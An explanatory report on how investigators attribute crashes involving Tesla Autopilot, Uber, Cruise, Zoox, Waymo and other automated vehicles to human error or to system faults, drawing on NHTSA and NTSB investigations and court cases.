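But this is weak evidence about triage. The severity of the harm could have increased both ratings even if blame by itself made people less interested in investigating. The researchers did not vary whether staff had made a mistake or equipment had failed. Participants could also call every incident important, because they had no limit on the number of investigations. *Closing investigations* found that, under the English health service's former framework for serious incidents, investigators' workloads were typically very demanding and much depended on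 a few people.

None of these experiments required participants to open or close an AI case. A direct test would give working triage staff realistic reports in two versions, one with a visible human error and one without. Both versions would have the same severity and the same information about the AI system. Staff could investigate only some of the reports, and requesting a system log would count toward that limit. Some of the logs would contain a fault, so researchers could count how many faults staff missed as well as how many cases they closed.

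The researchers would need about 385 decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of opened cases from 50% to 40%. Forty screeners judging 20 reports each could supply them, but more screeners would be needed if some reacted to human error much more strongly than others.

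## Crash reports on automated and driver-assisted vehicles

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies, under its Standing General Order, to report certain crashes in which a car's automation was on. NHTSA drew on those reports in its inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot. It sorted 956 crashes and published how many it set aside and why.

### What companies must report

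The order's third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. In it, NHTSA separates Level 2 driver assistance, which a person must supervise, from automated driving systems, which cover Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions but can prompt the driver to take over. A Level 4 system needs no driver within set limits, such as the streets of one city, and a Level 5 system would need no driver anywhere. A prototype counts as an automated driving system even if an employee sits at the wheel to supervise it.

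| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment or a strike on a vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
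| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

If a car fails to brake and dents another car's bumper, the company must report the crash only if the car has an automated driving system. NHTSA makes this distinction because an automated system does all the driving without a driver's involvement.

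The order's 30-second window before a crash matters because systems often disengage just before impact. In the sixteen crashes at emergency and road maintenance scenes that NHTSA reviewed in 2022, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average. If companies had to report only whether the system was on at impact, they could have classed some of those crashes as ordinary human driving.

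### The dispute over renewing the order

In May 2026, NHTSA asked the Office of Management and Budget, which must approve federal data collection, for another three years of crash reporting. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order's current terms and said it planned to write them into a regulation. It expects about 3,704 crash reports a year on driver assistance and 5,425 on automated driving, although far more cars have driver assistance. It declined to require near-miss reports, mileage figures or independent checks of company reports, partly because of the extra work. It also said it uses the reports to judge whether manufacturers design adequately for foreseeable misuse.

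The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, wants to end mandatory reporting for Level 2. It argues that reporting should not be required for any system that "requires the driver to maintain attention and remain in control". That would make the driver's responsibility a reason not to collect the report. The Alliance also has stronger arguments. About half of new vehicles now offer some Level 2 assistance, so companies have to check a growing number of crashes, and a requirement on that scale should arguably go through formal rulemaking. The Alliance adds that owners' complaints and the older early-warning reports would still alert NHTSA to faults.

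The Autopilot inquiry gives some idea of how well those other sources work. Of the 467 crashes that NHTSA kept for analysis, 12 appeared in owners' complaints and 10 in the early-warning records of deaths and injuries. The order and news reports together supplied 421, and Tesla supplied 259, with many crashes appearing in more than one source. However, NHTSA opened the inquiry in August 2021, only six weeks after issuing the order, because of eleven crashes at emergency scenes, so it could evidently spot a conspicuous pattern without the order.

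The Alliance also wants to cut the 30-second window to five seconds, to match a United Nations rule. In 55 of the Autopilot crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, and 43 of those cars crashed within five seconds. The shorter window might have excluded up to 12 of the 55, depending on whether cruise control, which stayed on, still counted. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers and for drivers confused about which functions are on.

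Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, supports the renewal but thinks the order lets companies withhold too much. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives the full report, so redaction doesn't affect its triage. But outsiders checking whether NHTSA closed a case too quickly may be unable to read what the company wrote about the driver or the system. In November, Hill and Parkinson raised the same concern about the public versions of Tesla's reports in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026).

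Consumer Reports also objects that a company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Ford learned of one of the two fatal crashes involving its hands-free system from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when the NTSB called after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data collection to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to look for crashes wherever they have the technical means. That requirement would still leave a gap because, as the NTSB points out, no federal rule requires these systems to record crash data.

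### Where the 94% figure comes from

People often cite the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. It comes from a survey in which researchers went to crash scenes across the United States, usually before the police had cleared them. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) covers 5,471 of these crashes, from July 2005 to December 2007.

The researchers treated each crash as a simple chain of events leading to a "critical event" that made the crash imminent, such as a car leaving its lane. The "critical reason" was the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure in the chain. They normally chose one critical reason per crash and attributed it to a driver, a vehicle, the road or the weather. NHTSA warned that the choice could be subjective and cautioned against interpreting it as the cause of the crash or an assignment of fault.

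In one crash, a pickup driver tried to overtake a minivan in the rain, lost control, and hit a barrier and then the minivan. The pickup's rear tires had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left. NHTSA chose this crash to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, and the researchers listed the tires as an associated factor. But they gave the critical reason as the driver's decision to drive too fast for heavy rain, so the crash counts towards the 94%. They sometimes attributed the critical reason to something other than the driver, such as the road when a woman drove through a stop sign completely covered by leaves.

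Because the driver is the backup in supervised automation, this method would attribute almost every avoidable crash to the driver.

The researchers attributed the critical reason to the driver in 5,096 crashes, or 93%. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) put the share at 94% after weighting the sample to represent the whole country. Vehicles accounted for about 2%, and road and weather conditions for another 2% or so. The figure for vehicles is weak evidence that they were sound, because the researchers mainly looked at the outside, which could reveal worn tires but seldom an internal fault. The survey also predates systems like Autopilot.

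State agencies and the federal Department of Transportation later presented the memo as finding that 94% of serious crashes were "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. A Maine resident cited the memo to lawmakers to argue against vehicle safety inspections, although the researchers had hardly inspected the vehicles. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the statistic misleading in January 2022, and NHTSA removed it from its materials days later, according to Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022).

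The more modest claim that drivers contribute to nearly all crashes has better support. Stanford CIS (2013), a research centre at Stanford's law school, cites a 1980 British study in which human error or impairment was the main factor in 95% of crashes, and a 2001 American study in which drivers' behaviour caused or contributed to 99%. Neither figure rules out that the vehicle also contributed to those crashes.

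### How NHTSA sorted 956 Autopilot crashes

The Autopilot inquiry went further than the survey because investigators could examine the cars' recorded data. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down all 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

| Decision | Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
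| Kept | Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Kept | Driver accidentally switched off automatic steering | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside | Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside | Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside | Full Self-Driving Beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside | Other | 37 | 0 |
| | Total | 956 | 29 |

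Full Self-Driving is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, and the beta was a test version. The crashes NHTSA set aside included 16 of the 29 fatal ones.

Investigators studied video, data recorders and logs in depth for 446 crashes up to August 2022. For 510 crashes from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some of the crashes. They set aside 19% of the first group and 16% of the second because another vehicle was at fault. The share would probably have risen if Tesla had tended to blame other drivers in its accounts.

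The share of frontal collisions fell much more, from 32% of the first group to 13% of the second. The mix of crashes may have changed, since NHTSA collected the two groups differently. It may also be harder to establish from a written account that a driver had time to react. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How inattention became evidence about the design

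For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. A car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres in five seconds. Investigators also had data on how 135 drivers responded, and 82% either did not brake or braked only in the last second.

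An investigator with one of these files could reasonably have written "driver inattention" and closed it. Even with all the files pooled, NHTSA needed evidence linking the inattention to the car, because 211 crashes with inattentive drivers could have come from 211 separate lapses.

Part of that evidence was that the drivers had satisfied Autopilot's attention check. In a single crash, the driver might have looked away just after touching the wheel. But NHTSA found late or missing driver reactions across all of Tesla's hardware versions and in varied circumstances, so the check evidently failed to keep drivers attentive.

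NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its automatic steering. The other systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it without further action by the driver. Tesla's design could therefore discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" might also lead drivers to trust the system too much, and called Tesla "an industry outlier" in its approach to driver assistance.

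The 111 crashes in which drivers accidentally switched off the automatic steering would also have been easy to close as driver error if reviewed one at a time. In these crashes, the driver turned the wheel slightly too hard, which cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane, usually within seconds. NHTSA concluded that the key contributor was the drivers' disengagement together with the design.

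NHTSA had no reliable crash rates to compare across companies, which is the weakest part of the case. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, but mostly when an air bag or similar device goes off, and air bags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that police reported in 2021. Most of the rival companies that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes. NHTSA therefore did not base its finding on the number of reports from each company. The inquiry supports the view that Autopilot's design encouraged inattention, but NHTSA did not measure how much more often Autopilot users looked away than drivers using other systems.

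### What sorting by fault could hide

NHTSA set aside 165 crashes, four of them fatal, because another vehicle was at fault, but that does not establish whether Autopilot responded well. If a driver cuts in front of a Tesla and brakes hard, that driver may be entirely to blame, yet Autopilot might still have reacted a second late, and a faster reaction might have prevented the crash. The published table does not show how Autopilot responded in these 165 crashes.

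Plausible human-error explanations can also hide faults in reports on automated cars. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 crashes involving these cars from July 2021 to June 2025. In 94% of 303 sideswipes involving light vehicles travelling in the same direction, the other vehicle struck the automated one. In one crash, an automated car stopped at the kerb on a one-lane road to let someone out, and the passenger opened the door into the path of an SUV. The company noted that the passenger was not wearing a seat belt. The passenger's mistake seems to explain the crash, but an investigator could also ask why the car stopped there and whether it warned the passenger about the SUV. NHTSA recognises that automation can contribute to a crash while the car is stationary, but since 2025 its reporting order has excluded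 many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car.

NHTSA had good reasons for the exclusion in its Autopilot inquiry. It wanted to know whether the system kept drivers attentive, and a crash in which someone else runs a red light provides little evidence of that. Including such crashes would have taken time and given Tesla an easy way to dispute the findings. Excluding them also did not make the case against Autopilot look stronger than it was, because NHTSA drew its conclusions from patterns within the crashes it kept, not from their share of the total.

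A small audit could have tested whether Autopilot had reacted badly in any of the 165 excluded crashes. If it had done so in one in ten, a random sample of 30 would have had a better than 95% chance of including at least one such crash. Investigators already had video or logs for many of the excluded crashes.

The 131 crashes with too little information may differ from the rest, because a Tesla may fail to send its data if the crash damages its antenna or it has no mobile signal. However, about 3% of them were fatal, the same share as for all 956 crashes.

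The 81 crashes that NHTSA judged unrelated, or in which Autopilot was not fully on, show that initial suspicion of the system can be wrong. Seven were fatal, perhaps because a death in a Tesla is especially likely to attract allegations about Autopilot. In a recent example, in June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. Early reports said that driver assistance was on, but federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

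### Tesla after the recall

Tesla's recall in December 2023 was meant to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and controls. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot inquiry in April 2024, it opened a recall query the same day to check whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had already received the update, and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, so inattentive drivers could go without it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had made other, apparently related changes outside the recall.

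Later inquiries have focused more on what the software does. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Attentive drivers could often have prevented these violations, just as attentive Autopilot users could often have braked for a parked truck. Yet NHTSA described the problem as the system breaking traffic law, and did not first have to show that the system made drivers inattentive.

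NHTSA does not pursue every complaint about Tesla's software to a recall. In July 2026 it closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) attributes the closure to a low demonstrated hazard, a reason unrelated to human error.

Tesla's Cybercab began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) describes an inquiry, opened the day service began, into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so if it fails to brake, nobody inside can be at fault for not taking over.

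### Avride's safety operators

Avride tests automated cars in Texas with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. An employee was supervising the car in every crash, so an investigator could have attributed each one to the employee's failure to intervene, much as the Autopilot crashes first appeared to be the drivers' fault.

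NHTSA instead questioned the system's competence from the start. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos of cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow-moving traffic and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency also criticises failures to avoid vehicles entering the lane ahead. In the Autopilot inquiry, it might have set aside some crashes of this kind as another vehicle's fault.

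NHTSA learned of all 16 crashes from reports filed under the order and had received no complaints from the public about them. The order counts Avride's cars as automated even with an operator on board. If they had counted as Level 2, NHTSA might never have learned of most of these crashes, because the one alleged injury was minor.

Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes cars that could veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane with little warning, leaving the operator "with inadequate time to intervene effectively". Such short warning is a better reason to look for causes other than operator error than the fact that the car was automated. In more than half of the measurable Autopilot collisions, by contrast, drivers had at least five seconds to see the hazard, so NHTSA had to explain why they did not use that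 time.

Operators may have had enough time to react in some of the Avride crashes. An operator could often see a stopped vehicle well in advance, and neither document gives the time the operator had in each crash. The recall covers only the sideways movements, although NHTSA is also investigating failures to slow down and collisions with stationary objects.

Avride had changed the software to correct the sideways movements by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. It decided only in August, after reviewing the crashes together with near misses and operator takeovers, that the earlier behaviour warranted a recall report. That review included cases in which the operator intervened successfully, and the order does not require companies to report interventions unless a crash follows. Avride is also adding a collision warning for operators.

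The Avride investigation moved much faster than the Autopilot inquiry, which took more than two years to produce a recall. Avride's fleet is small, the company owns every car, and NHTSA had video of every crash. Blaming the operator would also have done little to protect Avride, because it chooses, trains and employs its operators. Tesla's drivers are customers, so a finding of driver error can shift responsibility away from Tesla.

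## Crashes first explained by human error

NHTSA questioned Avride's software from the start, but several of the best-known crashes involving automation were first blamed on human error. The system's role emerged later, usually when someone obtained logs or video missing from the first account. In other cases, most notably reviews of unintended acceleration, investigators examined the cars closely and still concluded that the driver was responsible.

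### Williston: one crash, two conclusions

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it, which tore off the roof and killed the driver.

At first, the two drivers' errors seemed to explain the crash. The Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for failing to yield. The Tesla driver had neither braked nor steered to avoid the truck, although the day was clear. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) lists other details that could have made the case easier to close. The truck driver's blood contained THC, the active ingredient in marijuana, and he had had 15 phone conversations while driving that day, though apparently none at the time of the crash. The Tesla driver was going 9 mph over the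 speed limit and had eight speeding violations on record.

NHTSA sent crash investigators to the site in June and opened a defect investigation a week later to examine the car's automated systems. The NTSB learned of the circumstances from that investigation, seven weeks after the crash, and began its own.

NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the agency found no defect. The car's emergency braking was designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not to respond to vehicles crossing its path. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed their systems to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. Tesla's engineers had also considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and NHTSA judged that the company's safeguards dealt with the risk.

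The agency calculated that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often after Tesla installed its automatic steering. This was weak evidence about Autopilot, because the calculation covered all driving after installation, including driving with Autopilot off.

The NTSB found that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The car displayed a warning seven times and followed six of those warnings with a chime. The warnings never escalated to the second chime, so the driver evidently did enough each time to stop them.

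The road was also unsuitable. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on limited-access highways, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps. Other vehicles could cross this highway at junctions. The software nevertheless classed it as a preferred road and would have let the car travel at up to 90 mph.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways the manual warned against.

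NHTSA and the NTSB agreed on most of the facts. Both thought the driver had been inattentive and the braking system had worked as designed. They reached different conclusions because NHTSA was looking for a safety defect and gave weight to how the car compared with its competitors, while the NTSB asked what had contributed to this crash. The NTSB's finding describes an AI fault even if NHTSA was right that the car had no legal defect.

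NHTSA's reasoning about the driver's attention was less convincing than its reasoning about the brakes. It described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable", and credited Tesla with strengthening the warnings in September 2016. Under the new settings, a car going over 45 mph with no vehicle ahead first warned the driver after two minutes without hands on the wheel. The Williston driver last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, so the new timing might not have triggered a warning in that period. However, the update also disabled automatic steering after repeated warnings, so it might have done so earlier in the trip.

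The Williston crash shows that even a deep investigation can leave driver error as the main explanation. NHTSA tested cars, subpoenaed records and questioned manufacturers. Seven years and hundreds of crashes later, the agency found that Autopilot's controls on driver engagement were too weak.

If investigators had closed the case quickly, they would have missed the record of those 25 seconds, because the car had no standard crash recorder and the NTSB needed Tesla's own software to retrieve and interpret the data. Police could establish at the roadside that the driver had not reacted, but they had no way to tell how long the car had allowed the driver to be inattentive.

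### Tempe: two people to blame

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

The next day, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. According to Fortune (2018), the chief had watched the car's video and thought the collision would have been hard to avoid in any driving mode, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". The police then released the video, and CBS News described how the operator looked down until seconds before the crash. The explanation shifted from the pedestrian's error to the operator's.

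The video was a poor guide to what the car could detect. The car's headlights lit Herzberg only a second or two before impact, but it also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light and works in the dark. NTSB investigators found from the sensor data that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reported. The software switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a pedestrian and something else. It did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, and it could not predict Herzberg's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

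Even then, the car's braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, according to KPBS (2019). Uber told the NTSB that software it revised after the crash would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own claim, but it suggests that an automated car could have avoided the collision despite the darkness.

The NTSB also investigated how Uber ran its tests. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut the number of people supervising each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. A second person might have watched the road or noticed that the operator was looking down.

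NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) still named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of operators, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The human explanations were therefore partly right, but they left out most of what an engineer could fix.

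Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This outcome does not conflict with the NTSB's findings about the software, because the criminal case concerned only who had committed a crime.

If the inquiry had ended with the police video, Uber's sensor data would probably have stayed out of the public record. The video appeared to support the first explanation, and a careful officer who rewatched it could have become more confident in a mistaken view of what the car could detect.

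### Cruise and Zoox: when someone else makes the first mistake

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her.

Cruise told journalists about the hit-and-run driver and said its car had braked hard, both of which were true. But after stopping, the car had tried to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact can be sensible because it clears the lane, but here the car should have stayed still.

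The hit-and-run is a strong explanation for how the pedestrian ended up in front of the Cruise car, but it does not explain the dragging. Someone who treated the event as a single collision could easily have used it to explain both.

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise planned to show officials the video rather than explain it, but connection problems interfered with some of the showings, and its staff did not describe the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video.

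Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written crash reports to NHTSA. In November 2023, it recalled the software in 950 cars to stop them from pulling over after similar collisions. In 2024, it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Later that year, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

The first account left out the part of the video after the car's first stop. The fault was visible there without complex analysis, but an official who watched only up to that stop would have seen a car responding to someone else's crime. NHTSA's crash-reporting requirement also gave little protection, because the agency initially depended on the company's description of the crash.

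In two crashes, automated Toyota Highlanders that Amazon's Zoox was testing braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. Both riders had minor injuries. Police and insurers usually presume that the following driver is at fault in a rear-end crash, because drivers should leave enough room to stop.

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation that focused on why the Zoox cars had braked. In 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles because it could cause unexpected hard braking, and NHTSA closed its investigation. The motorcyclists may still have been following too closely, but a human driver who braked hard for no reason could share the blame for such a crash, and the recall suggests that the software had a similar problem.

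NHTSA looked for a common cause after only two crashes. If an analyst had coded each one as "struck from behind", the motorcyclists' positions would have seemed a sufficient explanation, and the reason for the braking would have stayed in Zoox's logs. Faults of this kind are especially easy to overlook in rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes too readily will nearly always be the one in front.

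### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the Tahoe. The driver told police at the scene that he had dropped his phone and looked down.

The driver had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that this made the driver solely responsible and that no car on sale at the time would have prevented the crash. The argument is a serious one, because holding down the accelerator conflicts with braking, and designers have good reasons to let drivers override automation.

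Benavides's family and Angulo settled with the driver and sued Tesla. Their lawyers argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on a road with cross traffic, and that Tesla's warnings and marketing had encouraged drivers to rely on the system. The NTSB had raised the first point after the Williston crash, when it recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

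The plaintiffs in the lawsuit also obtained data that the police investigation had not. Tesla had said for years that it could not find a set of crash data from the car. A forensic expert for the plaintiffs recovered information from the car's computer showing that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla then found the data on its servers. It said it had made a mistake and denied hiding the data on purpose. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to show the jury what the car had detected before impact.

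In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict.

The jury gave the driver twice as much responsibility as Tesla, so it did not reject the human explanation. But its percentages measure legal responsibility, and an engineer could not use them to estimate how much a different design would have reduced the chance of the crash. The verdict also complicates the prediction by Awad and colleagues that the public would react too weakly when a driver and an automated system both err. These jurors punished the company heavily, but only after a trial with expert witnesses and recovered data.

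An investigator who closed the case based on the driver's admission would have been right about the phone and the accelerator, but would not have had the car's record of the scene ahead. Tesla's statement that it did not have the data could have made further inquiry look pointless.

### Waymo and the remote agent

People can still make mistakes in running Waymo's driverless cars. When a car's software is uncertain about a situation, it can send a question to a remote employee, who gives information or advice but does not steer the car. Waymo calls this remote assistance.

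On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other vehicles passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

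Two days after the NTSB published this account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran it under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline was wrong, because the NTSB had labelled its account preliminary and had not yet determined the probable cause. The magazine reported in the article that the investigation was continuing, but a reader who saw only the headline would have thought it was over.

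The agent's answer was wrong and, on the available evidence, directly led the car to move. But the car had to ask a person about signals flashing in front of it, and it proceeded on that one answer. The NTSB's account does not explain what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or whether the car's sensors still registered the stop arms as it drove off. If they did, Waymo could have designed the car to wait for a second opinion.

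The remote agent's error also cannot explain the incidents that led to the recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced them to software. Its cars were designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

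| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September 2025 | First incident that Waymo later attributes to it |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | The remote agent answers "No" |
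| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

NHTSA opened its investigation because of media reports that followed an incident in Georgia, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The incident also prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its bus cameras. The district found 20 illegal passes, none of which its bus drivers had reported to it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Waymo had noticed an early incident through its own monitoring, and found the software cause in October while analysing why incidents were increasing.

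By late November, the district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed its fix was sufficient. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district had counted 24 violations by January, some after the fix.

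Waymo's software was still under investigation in November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles and seeks to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

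Only one of those incidents is known to involve a remote agent's mistake. If NHTSA finds that agents gave wrong answers in many of the others, the original software fix may have worked as intended, and the problem would be when the cars request help and how agents answer. If most of the cars passed buses without input from an agent, the software would be the likelier cause. Someone who closed the January case as an agent's error would not have compared it with the others, and might have recommended only that Waymo retrain its agents.

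Waymo has some evidence on its side. None of the incidents that led to its software recall involved a collision. The company also said it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), although NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of school-bus violations, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers fairly would require knowing how often each encountered a stopped school bus. Even if Waymo's cars did better overall, they could still have a fault that the company ought to fix.

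### When the human explanation survived

Drivers who report that a car accelerated by itself often blame its electronics. Investigators have repeatedly concluded that many of these drivers pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake, an error called pedal misapplication. The June 2026 crash into a house in Texas is a recent example.

Toyota's cars received the most thorough review. In 2009 and 2010, the company recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal itself could stick. Many owners suspected the electronic throttle was also at fault, and NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate.

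NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In 2011, they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause the large, dangerous throttle openings drivers described. NHTSA examined data recorders from 58 cars whose drivers had reported unintended acceleration. More than half showed no braking before the crash, as investigators would expect if the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

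This evidence supports a human explanation much more strongly than an admission or a police officer's impression does. The investigators had tested the rival explanation, and pressing the accelerator can by itself cause a crash in a car that works perfectly. But in the Autopilot cases, a driver's glance at a phone would not have caused a crash unless the system had also failed.

The floor mats and sticking pedals were real defects, however, and in 2014 Toyota admitted misleading customers about them and paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation. NASA also cautioned that its failure to find an electronic cause did not prove that one was impossible.

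In *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable in 2013 for a crash in which a Camry sped out of control, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. A software expert who had reviewed the source code for the plaintiffs testified that a memory error could stop the program controlling the throttle and leave the throttle open, but there was no direct proof that this had happened in that car. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The jury could be right about this crash without contradicting NHTSA's view of the many cars whose drivers never braked.

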